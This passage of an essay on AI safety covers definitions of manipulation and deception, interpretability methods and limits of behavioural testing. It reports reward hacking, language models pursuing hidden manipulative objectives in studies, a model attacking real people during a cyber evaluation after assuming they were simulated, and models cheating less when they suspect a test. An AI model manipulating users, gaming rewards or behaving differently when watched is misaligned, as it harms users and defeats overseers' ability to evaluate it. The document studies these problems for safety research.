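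A system has *intent*, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about whether it has a mind. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying out random actions. One proposed test is whether the system had an alternative, and whether its action was at least as good as any other according to its own world model and utility function. We can apply this test to the garden assistants because we can read their world models and utility functions. We usually can't do that with a language model, and it may not divide up the world as people do. Its planning might not look like planning to influence anybody, even if it results in influence.

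*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. Nagging would then count as coercion, which seems too strong. It is also unclear what the person must be unaware of. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender system works, but that doesn't make every recommendation manipulative.

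On one definition, an action causes *harm* if the person would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, we have to decide how the person would have changed anyway and which changes are bad. Manipulation may not need to be harmful. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and some would call that beneficial manipulation. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

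### A formal definition of deception

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Francis Rhys Ward and others have defined it mathematically, using a causal graph of chance events, decisions and payoffs. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, which refers only to how agents behave:

- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
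- An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed, the agent would be willing to switch.
- S *deceives* T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement, the statement is false, and S doesn't believe it.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its strength and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

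Suppose the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends, as a strong one does. The opponent's policy makes sense too, because 90% of the signallers that defend are strong. We can now check the definition when the signaller is weak:

1. The opponent acts as though it had seen a strong signaller, and would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. It therefore has a false belief.
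2. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and 2 for defending, and would switch. Preventing the attack was its reason for defending.
3. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so it doesn't count as believing that it is strong. (By the same test it doesn't believe that it is weak, although it has observed this.)

The weak signaller therefore deceives the opponent.

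The definition also covers some true statements. Suppose the selling assistant would send its reply whether or not the sprinkler had been on, and the owner books a repair but wouldn't have if they had learned that the sprinkler was off. If it was off, the assistant has deceived the owner without stating anything false, but if it ran during the rain, the same reply isn't deception. That is a reasonable use of the word, but an inspector shouldn't think better of the assistant in the second case, since it would have sent the reply either way.

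Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first removed the link from the signaller's choice to its opponent's during training, much like deleting the arrow from reply to belief in the garden net. This worked in the game above but failed in another, where the signaller could score only by influencing another player's guess at a number, because without the link it learned nothing. The second method checked each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejected deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games, but it had to go through every possible situation, which may be impractical in anything much larger.

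### Two advisers with one world model

Two hypothetical programs advise people about a drug. Half the users would gain 10 points of welfare by taking it, and half would lose 10. Each program can send either a plain message that explains who should take the drug and who should avoid it, or an alarming message that focuses on what happens to people who go untreated. After the plain message, 90% of those who would gain and 10% of those who would lose take the drug. After the alarming message, 90% of both groups take it.

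Both programs store these figures in the same Bayes net. One program picks the message that gives the highest average welfare, and the other picks the message that gets the most people to take the drug. For the plain message, the two scores are

welfare = 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 4,

uptake = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

For the alarming message, uptake is 0.9, and welfare is 0 because the gains and losses cancel out. The table also gives the scores in two situations where the drug would help everybody.

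| Situation | Plain message (welfare, uptake) | Alarming message (welfare, uptake) | Welfare adviser picks | Uptake adviser picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half would gain and half would lose | 4, 0.5 | 0, 0.9 | Plain | Alarming |
| All would gain | 9, 0.9 | 9, 0.9 | Either | Either |
| All would gain, but only 70% take the drug after the plain message | 7, 0.7 | 9, 0.9 | Alarming | Alarming |

When half the users would lose, the advisers behave differently because they maximise different quantities, although their world models have the same format and content. The uptake adviser's world model contains the fact that its message harms people, but this does not affect the score. The difference in what they maximise is also structural, at a higher level than the data format, because it concerns which variable the planner uses to rank the messages. An inspector who found that variable and knew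 what it stood for could tell the advisers apart. Byrnes is therefore right about format in this example, and Mayer is right that some facts about a program's structure matter.

When everyone would gain, the messages tie and behaviour reveals nothing about the objective. More generally, if a share p of users would gain and people respond as they did at first, the plain message beats the alarming one on welfare by

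[9p − (1 − p)] − [9p − 9(1 − p)] = 8(1 − p).

The difference is 4 points when half of the people would gain from the drug, but only 0.08 points when 99% would. A behavioural test can tell the advisers apart only if it includes people the drug would harm.

In the last row, the adviser with the better objective frightens its users. Under the formal definition, this isn't deception, since the users act on the belief that the drug will help them, and it will. They are also better off on average. On the trickery account, the adviser manipulates them if it makes them more afraid than the illness warrants. Klenk's view leads to a similar conclusion, because the alarming message works equally well on people who have no reason to take the drug. These two accounts seem right here, since users who found out could fairly complain about how the adviser treated them.

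The welfare adviser will also accept harm to some users. Suppose 10% of users would lose, and the plain message persuades 70% of those who would gain and 10% of those who would lose. The alarming message still scores higher, 7.2 to 6.2, although it persuades 90% of those who would lose.

A good objective therefore doesn't rule out manipulation unless it also accounts for the means. In the last row of the table, a penalty of more than 2 points on the alarming message would make the welfare adviser send the plain one. But a designer can only set such a penalty for messages known in advance, so a system that writes its own messages needs a general rule.

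### Whether a general rule is possible

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled way to separate good advice from manipulation. He suspects that no definition useful for alignment exists. An earlier LessWrong post, *how much can value learning be disentangled*, raised the same doubt. The main difficulty is that people's goals aren't fixed, and good advice can change them just as manipulation can.

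One proposal would penalise an AI for any difference between what a person ends up wanting and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But a true fact can change what someone wants, so the penalty would discourage the plain message about the drug as well. We could instead ask what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doesn't know how to train an AI to aim at it.

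He sees more promise in an AI that supplies information without trying to bring about any particular decision. But he wants AI to explain important and unfamiliar ideas, and doubts it can do this well without caring whether people understand them. Since beliefs affect desires, the AI would then be steering both. This objection is weaker in the drug example, because an adviser could aim to give users an accurate estimate of their chance of benefiting and ignore whether they take the drug. This would be harder with someone who asks what to want from life, because it is less clear what an accurate answer would be.

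Byrnes also thinks that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We say that Bob manipulated Ahmed when we trace Ahmed's action to Bob's will rather than his own. But Ahmed's desires always have earlier causes, and Byrnes expects the distinction to mean less to an AI the better it can predict Ahmed. He points out that people who are good at changing minds tend to call it inspiration or leadership, and an AI with a strong goal might likewise regard all its influence as helpful advice.

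A commenter replied that a general intelligence has to stop its own parts from overwriting each other's goals, which suggests that there is some natural notion of non-manipulation. Byrnes answered that human minds don't contain parts as separate as this argument assumes.

The lawyer Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition of manipulation is good enough for a law against certain kinds of it. Such a definition may also be good enough for an AI system with modest abilities. Byrnes is concerned with much more capable systems, which could find forms of manipulation that the definition leaves out.

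### Measuring manipulation by language models

Researchers who measure manipulation have to choose a definition, and the choice affects what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Suppose the selling assistant's maker puts a notice about the commission on the screen. The assistant no longer manipulates owners if manipulation requires a hidden objective, but it does if manipulation means withholding relevant information, because it still leaves out the rain.

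*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports an experiment that resembles the example of the two advisers. In it, 233 people each discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent aimed to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective, and the third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Both agents with hidden objectives swayed people's decisions, and the one without the tactics could be just as effective.

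In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions, and treat whether it is wrong as a separate question. They therefore gave the language model GPT-4o both harmful and prosocial hidden objectives. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful objective was to increase dependence on the chatbot, and a prosocial one was to offer real support. The 1,035 participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language didn't correlate with how far participants' beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on this design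 to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can reduce its effects.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whether or not the attempt succeeds. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, the model Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to a version with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with the same goal but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

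In the policy conversations, another language model checked Gemini's replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more often than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. This comparison counts any change of belief, including change that honest arguments produced. Appeals to fear were associated with less change in belief, so the alarming message in the drug example might not work as well on real people.

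*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines a model as manipulative if it distorts, withholds or structures information in ways that undermine informed decisions. This definition covers the missing rain and makes no claim about the model's intentions. The study tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. In a sales task, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions about a product, and the score was the share of misleading or false answers. In a bargaining task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them, and an overstatement of more than 10% counted as manipulation.

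A model's rank for manipulativeness on one task barely predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.055 across the first five tasks. The most manipulative model in a debating task was the least manipulative in sales. Each model kept the same architecture and weights in every task, so its storage format can't explain why it manipulated more in one task than in another.

Zaman and colleagues suggest that how much a model needs manipulation to succeed matters most in tasks about facts, whereas instructions and rewards matter more in tasks about the model's own commitments and actions. This division is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for results being grouped by task (p = 0.106), although the sixth task fitted a prediction they had registered in advance. *CogManip* (2026), which tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, also found that benign and malicious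 prompts affect manipulation differently.

### Unexpected good solutions and reward hacking

We can analyse Byrnes's other contrast in much the same way. Suppose the garden robot loses 0.1 points for each step, and that turning the sprinkler head takes three steps while putting a lid over the moisture sensor takes one. A robot that gets 1 point for a dry sensor reading scores 0.7 for turning the head and 0.9 for using the lid, so it covers the sensor. A robot with the same world model that gets the point for a dry pavement scores 0.7 for turning the head and −0.1 for using the lid, so it turns the head.

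Suppose either robot could also shut off all the garden's water in one step. The robot that maximises dryness would score 0.9 for this and let the plants die. It resembles the welfare adviser that frightens its users, because its owner shares its goal but also cares about something the goal leaves out.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that the same optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploits. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move, now known as Move 37, was brilliant. By contrast, a cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards.

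Both systems search for whatever scores well. AlphaGo's reward was for winning, which is what its developers wanted, while the cleaning robot's reward captures only part of what its owner wants. To tell a good surprise from a reward hack, we have to compare the quantity a system maximises with what people wanted from it. An inspector can't learn what people wanted by examining the system alone.

The two contrasts overlap when the reward is a person's approval. Developers often train language models to give answers that people rate highly, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this probably gives the models an incentive to win approval by any means. For example, an authoritative tone might lead a rater to approve a wrong answer, which would be reward hacking and possibly manipulation too.

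## Mechanisms, goals and behaviour as separate objects of interpretation

To tell a reward hack from a good surprise, an inspector has to find out what the system is maximising. The inspector can do this for the garden programs by reading their scoring rule, but nobody wrote one into a language model. The inspector could try to explain the model's mechanisms, work out its beliefs and goals, or study its behaviour, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

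### Beliefs and goals as well as concepts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes explaining an AI system's mechanisms from interpreting the system in terms of its *propositional attitudes*. A propositional attitude is a state, such as a belief or a desire, whose object is a proposition. Someone can believe that it is raining, want it to rain, or think there is a 25% chance that it will rain.

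Research on mechanisms often doesn't go this far. The explanation of the induction circuit describes an algorithm without referring to beliefs. Sparse autoencoders find features for concepts, but Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or be trying to cause one. Both garden assistants represent a repair visit when they predict the effects of the misleading reply, but only the selling assistant has the visit as its goal.

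Chalmers tries to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, though few people think it has a mind. He calls such states *generalized propositional attitudes* and thinks they can help explain what a system does even if they lack much of what we associate with human beliefs and desires.

### Thought logging

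Chalmers proposes that researchers build a *thought logging* system, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its propositional attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. The log of the selling garden assistant might look like this:

- Belief: it rained in the night.
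- Belief: a reply that leaves out the rain has a 20% chance of leading to a repair visit.
- Belief: a reply that mentions the rain has a 10% chance.
- Goal: the owner books a repair visit.
- Goal: send the reply that leaves out the rain.

The advising assistant's log could contain the same three beliefs. Chalmers would also like logs to record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

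He expects the work to take decades. A system may have infinitely many attitudes, since anyone who believes that it rained arguably also believes that it rained or snowed, that it rained or hailed, and so on. A log would therefore have to include only the attitudes that are active or most important. What a state represents may also depend on the system's surroundings, in which case the logging program would need facts about those surroundings as well as the code. Nobody has a complete theory of which computational states amount to which attitudes.

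Many existing theories of representation include two conditions, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the information condition and the use condition. A state that represents rain must reliably carry information about rain, and the system must use that information in later processing. Researchers can use probes to test whether the state carries the information, and interventions to test whether the system uses it.

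Probing suits beliefs better than goals. A belief that the pavement is dry should occur when the pavement is dry, but a system can have the goal of a dry pavement when the pavement is wet. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need examples in which they already knew the goal, and Chalmers sees no obvious way around this. He finds that each current method could supply only part of a log of a system's beliefs and goals.

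| Method | What it could add to a log | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: corrupt the question, then find which activations restore the answer | A single fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris | Covers one chosen fact at a time, and depends heavily on wording |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition is true, such as whether a board-game square holds a black piece | Training requires the right answers |
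| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of active features that nobody had to choose in advance | Most features seem to be concepts, and it isn't clear how they combine into propositions or attitudes |
| Chain of thought: the reasoning a model writes before answering | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often misstates the model's reasons and leaves a lot out |

The results of editing a model can be fragile. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer with the Eiffel Tower. It's hard to say whether such a model believes that the tower is in Rome.

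Chalmers doesn't think that a working log would guarantee safety, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The task level, which Marr called the "computational" level, covers what the system computes and why. The selling assistant, for example, looks for the reply that most often leads to a repair visit. The algorithm level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and gets from one to the other. The assistant does this by using a Bayes net to predict the effect of each reply. The implementation level covers the hardware that carries out these steps.

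The storage format belongs to the algorithm level. Replacing the net with a flat list changes the algorithm but not the task. Rewriting the scoring rule changes the task, and moving the program to another computer changes only the implementation. In these terms, Byrnes claims that knowing how a system represents the world, which is part of its algorithm, tells us little about its task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the levels to neural networks. They think we already know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of multiplying matrices of weights on computer chips, but lack good explanations at the other two levels. They also distinguish explanations that get a model's outputs right from explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's own. If we said the assistant looks up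 probabilities in a flat list, we would predict every reply correctly but be wrong about how it produces them. That mistake would matter to an engineer editing the network, but not to an owner who wanted to know what the assistant's goals were.

Describing a system's task doesn't settle whether the system has a goal. A pocket calculator has the task of adding numbers, but hardly anyone would say it wants the right answer.

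### Two views of what it is to have a goal

According to *representationalism*, a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents the outcome and plays the right role, for example by ranking plans. According to *interpretivism*, a system has a goal if the best overall reading of its behaviour attributes that goal to it. Millière and Buckner describe a strong view, close to interpretivism, that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend. Cappelen and Dever argue that we naturally describe language models as answering questions, and that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions. They conclude that we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to the models without looking inside them.

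The views disagree about some simple programs. Suppose a programmer makes a table of the selling assistant's replies in every situation it could face, then deletes the net and the scoring rule. The new program looks up its replies in the table and gives the same ones as before. A representationalist would say the new program doesn't have the goal of selling repairs, because nothing in it represents a repair visit. An interpretivist who goes by behaviour alone would say it has the goal if the original assistant did.

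An interpreter may have more than behaviour to go on. Chalmers contrasts two accounts from the 1970s of how to interpret a stranger. Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only how the stranger behaves, while David Lewis's knows every physical fact about him. Lewis's interpreter could notice that the new program is only a table and take that into account.

If representationalism is right, an inspector could find a goal before it affects visible behaviour, such as the selling assistant's goal on a night without rain. But the inspector could also search the table program, find no goal, and wrongly conclude that the program is safe. If interpretivism is right, there may be no goal component to find. Looking inside would still be useful, because it helps predict what a system would do in situations nobody has tried. For example, an inspector who read the whole table would know about the misleading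 reply without waiting for rain.

Interpretivism also creates a problem for thought logging. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract from 2026, argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit a system equally well, which would leave no unique log to recover. For safety purposes, an owner can use any of these sets if they all predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, but needs to know which is right if they agree only about the situations seen so far.

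### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of looking inside language models are too fragile to establish that the models have beliefs, desires or intentions. They criticise the common practice of listing the features that a belief should have, finding an internal state with those features, and concluding that the state is a belief. In one such list, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, beliefs should generally be true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide the system's output.

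Researchers have looked for such states by training probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on simple statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so the probes had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede argue that even a good probe might be reading an *acceptance* instead of a belief.

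To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, an electrician who has turned off the power may believe that a wire is dead but treat it as live when she is about to touch it, because a mistake could kill her. When she is only painting the wall next to it, she treats it as dead. What she accepts depends on the stakes, even though her belief stays the same and would change only with new evidence, such as a meter reading.

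Like a belief, an acceptance can guide output, occur across many subjects and fit with other acceptances. If most of what a system accepts is also true, accuracy won't separate the two states either. To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes without changing the evidence, and then do the reverse. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this, and that designing suitable training data would be a research project in itself.

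An incident in July 2026 suggests why the distinction could matter. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It may have believed that the people were real but assumed for the task that they weren't, or its answers and actions may have depended on different internal states. In either case, finding an accurate belief about the targets inside the model would not have shown that the targets were safe.

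Friedman and Duede raise similar doubts about intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams discusses experiments in which a language model plans the last word of a rhyming couplet. When the model had selected "hat", another possible rhyme, "cat", still influenced how it wrote the line. Williams takes this as evidence that the model lacks the kind of commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another open, so we can't interpret the result without knowing more about how the model behaves.

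Friedman and Duede are right that a single probe in a single setting can't show which attitude a system has. But researchers could also read a model's activations while varying the stakes and the evidence, which would combine internal and behavioural methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls a strict division between the two misleading, since researchers can use behavioural studies to decide which mechanisms to look for and to help choose between explanations. Friedman and Duede also want to keep internal methods, but they think behaviour has to come first.

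### Studying behaviour across contexts

Friedman and Duede borrow their positive proposal from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists long studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When the scientists watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

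Under this proposal, a language model's environment is a conversation. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They should look at what it does with its tools as well as what it writes.

In one of Friedman and Duede's examples, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether they picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. This is useful to know before relying on a model in long conversations, even without a view on whether models really believe anything. In another example, Duede and other researchers found that made-up answers tend to read more like stories, so an unusually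 story-like answer deserves extra checking.

Neither example involves a system with a hidden goal. For harder cases, Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. A rainy night is a much better test of whether a garden assistant is honest than a dry one, provided that the misleading reply is among the candidates. A dry night is not a severe test because the selling assistant would pass too.

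We know this only because we know the selling assistant's goal. An inspector who hadn't thought of repair commissions might test both assistants on a hundred rainless nights. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another. They regard slow, limited conclusions as appropriate for a powerful technology, but anyone deciding whether to release a system will need to predict its behaviour in untested contexts.

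### Two rewards in a corridor

Suppose an agent can step left or right along a corridor, or stop. A run ends when it stops or reaches a marked square. A *plain* reward gives 1 point for reaching the square. A *mixed* reward gives the same point, but also adds 0.6 for each step to the right and subtracts 0.6 for each step to the left. There is no discounting, so points count the same whenever they come. Steps in opposite directions cancel out, and the mixed reward for a run is

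(1 if the agent reaches the square, otherwise 0) + 0.6 × (steps right − steps left).

| Position of the marked square | Plain reward (reaching it, best alternative) | Mixed reward (reaching it, best alternative) | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right | 1, 0 | 2.2, 0.6 | Both go to the square |
| One step left, with a wall on the right | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0 | Both go to the square |
| Two steps left, with a wall on the right | 1, 0 | −0.2, 0 | Only the plain-reward agent goes |

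In the last case, the mixed-reward agent stays where it is. Without the wall, it would walk away from the square to collect points for going right. An observer who had seen only the first two cases could reasonably think both agents had the goal of reaching the square, and a test with the square on the left would have seemed to confirm this.

More tests would help, but they can't rule out every alternative. If the mixed reward used 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agents would first behave differently when the square was three steps to the left. If it used 0.01, the square would have to be more than a hundred steps away. Someone who could read the agents' rewards would see the difference immediately.

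### Predicting an agent whose goal we know

Even if we know an agent's goal, its observed behaviour may not be enough to predict its next choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that makes whichever decision its world model predicts will score best. The paper assumes that observers can see the agent's decisions and scores, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where they observe it. The observers know nothing else about its world model. The results hold whatever format the world model has.

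In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that make the same predictions about everything observed in training but different predictions about these new patients.

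| | Share who do well on A | Share who do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in training | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, on one world model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, on the other world model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with one model would choose B, and an AI with the other would choose A. To see how far apart such models can be, start with the 40% of training patients who already had this blood pressure. All of them did well on B, and half did well on A, which gives B a lead of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 as a share of all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at this blood pressure. The AI might expect all of them to do well on B and none on A, or the other way round. Its estimate of B's overall lead could therefore be anything from

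0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since the lead could be positive or negative, the observers can't rule out either treatment. They could predict more if the new situation were more familiar. If 90% of the training patients had already had this blood pressure, and B had the same lead of 0.2 among them, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.3 and the AI would be certain to choose B. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, the observers can't use its past behaviour to rule out any choice.

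Some questions about the AI's beliefs cannot be answered from its behaviour. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, and with it believing they are very unfair.

So far, the observers have known what the AI is maximising. In another example, the AI maximises its own idea of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measurement does. The range for B's lead then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observers know nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the measurement, the range is −1 to 1, and observing the AI's behaviour doesn't help them choose.

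These limits apply to an idealised agent, and we shouldn't expect a real language model to maximise anything so consistently. They are still a reason not to rely on behaviour alone in new situations. Information about the world model would narrow the range, for example if the observers learned that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once they allow for some third variable. To learn this, they would need to know what the world model represents, not just that it is a Bayes net. Researchers have looked for such information, and for goals, inside agents in grid worlds and language models with hidden objectives.

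### Models that suspect a test

Testing in more contexts is most useful if a system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, but models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test. Developers can also monitor systems in use. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

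A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not one thinks it is a test. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for suspicion inside Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations and tasks. Its automated judge linked the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the suspicion changed those choices.

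In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

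A drop of this size would make clean test results much less informative. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to never cheat or to cheat at Fable 5.2's rates, and we then see five independent runs without cheating. If the system doesn't know about the test, a cheater would produce five clean runs with probability 0.66⁵, or about 0.13, so the chance that the system is a cheater falls from 50% to 11%. If it does know, the probability is 0.93⁵, or about 0.70, and the chance falls only to 41%. We would then need 29 clean runs to reach 11%.

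Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, since Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that it was in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an evaluator needs to know whether the model suspected a test and whether that suspicion affected its behaviour. A model may not write its suspicions down, so some of the evidence has to come from its activations.

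## What knowledge of low-level structure is good for

Whether a tool can find a suspicion in a model's activations depends on the format in which the network stores it. This is the strongest reason to study formats, because a researcher who is wrong about the format may choose a tool that misses evidence present in the activations. Knowing the format won't show whether a system manipulates people.

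### A concept that linear probes miss

Suppose a garden assistant runs on a small neural network. One neuron is on if it rained in the night, and another is on if the assistant's next reply will mention rain. The reply is misleading about the rain when exactly one neuron of the two is on, because it then either leaves out rain that fell or reports rain that didn't.

| It rained (x₁) | Reply mentions rain (x₂) | Misleading? |
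|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds a constant, and answers yes if the total, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no linear probe gets more than three cases right. With weights of 1 and a constant of −0.5, for example, a probe gets only the last case wrong, flagging an honest report of rain.

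A probe trained by logistic regression does even worse here. If the four cases are equally common, its loss is lowest when both weights are zero, so it gives every reply a 50% chance of being misleading. A researcher might well conclude that the activations contain no information about misleading replies, although the two neurons together determine whether a reply is misleading. A probe that could also use the product of the activations would get every case right, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 for the misleading replies and 0 for the others.

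A flexible enough probe can work out things that the network itself never does, which is a drawback of using more flexible probes every time. For example, this assistant may never compare its reply with the weather, but such a probe could make the comparison itself. If the assistant does compare them, and a neuron in a later layer holds the result, a linear probe will find the concept there. It therefore helps a great deal to know which layer to read and in what form the network stores the answer.

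### Directions and superposition

Linear probes often work well in practice. One explanation is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a well-trained network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activations. An activation vector h would then be roughly a sum,

h ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the direction for a concept and each s is the strength with which the concept is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic with two parts. A network represents a combination of concepts, such as feedback in an informal style, by adding their directions. It represents intensity by length, so that a text that is only probably about Monday has a smaller amount of the Monday direction.

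*Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but they could store five concepts if the directions were evenly spaced, 72° apart. To read a concept, we take the dot product of h with the concept's direction. If only concept 1 is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1. The readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly picks out concept 1 as the only active concept.

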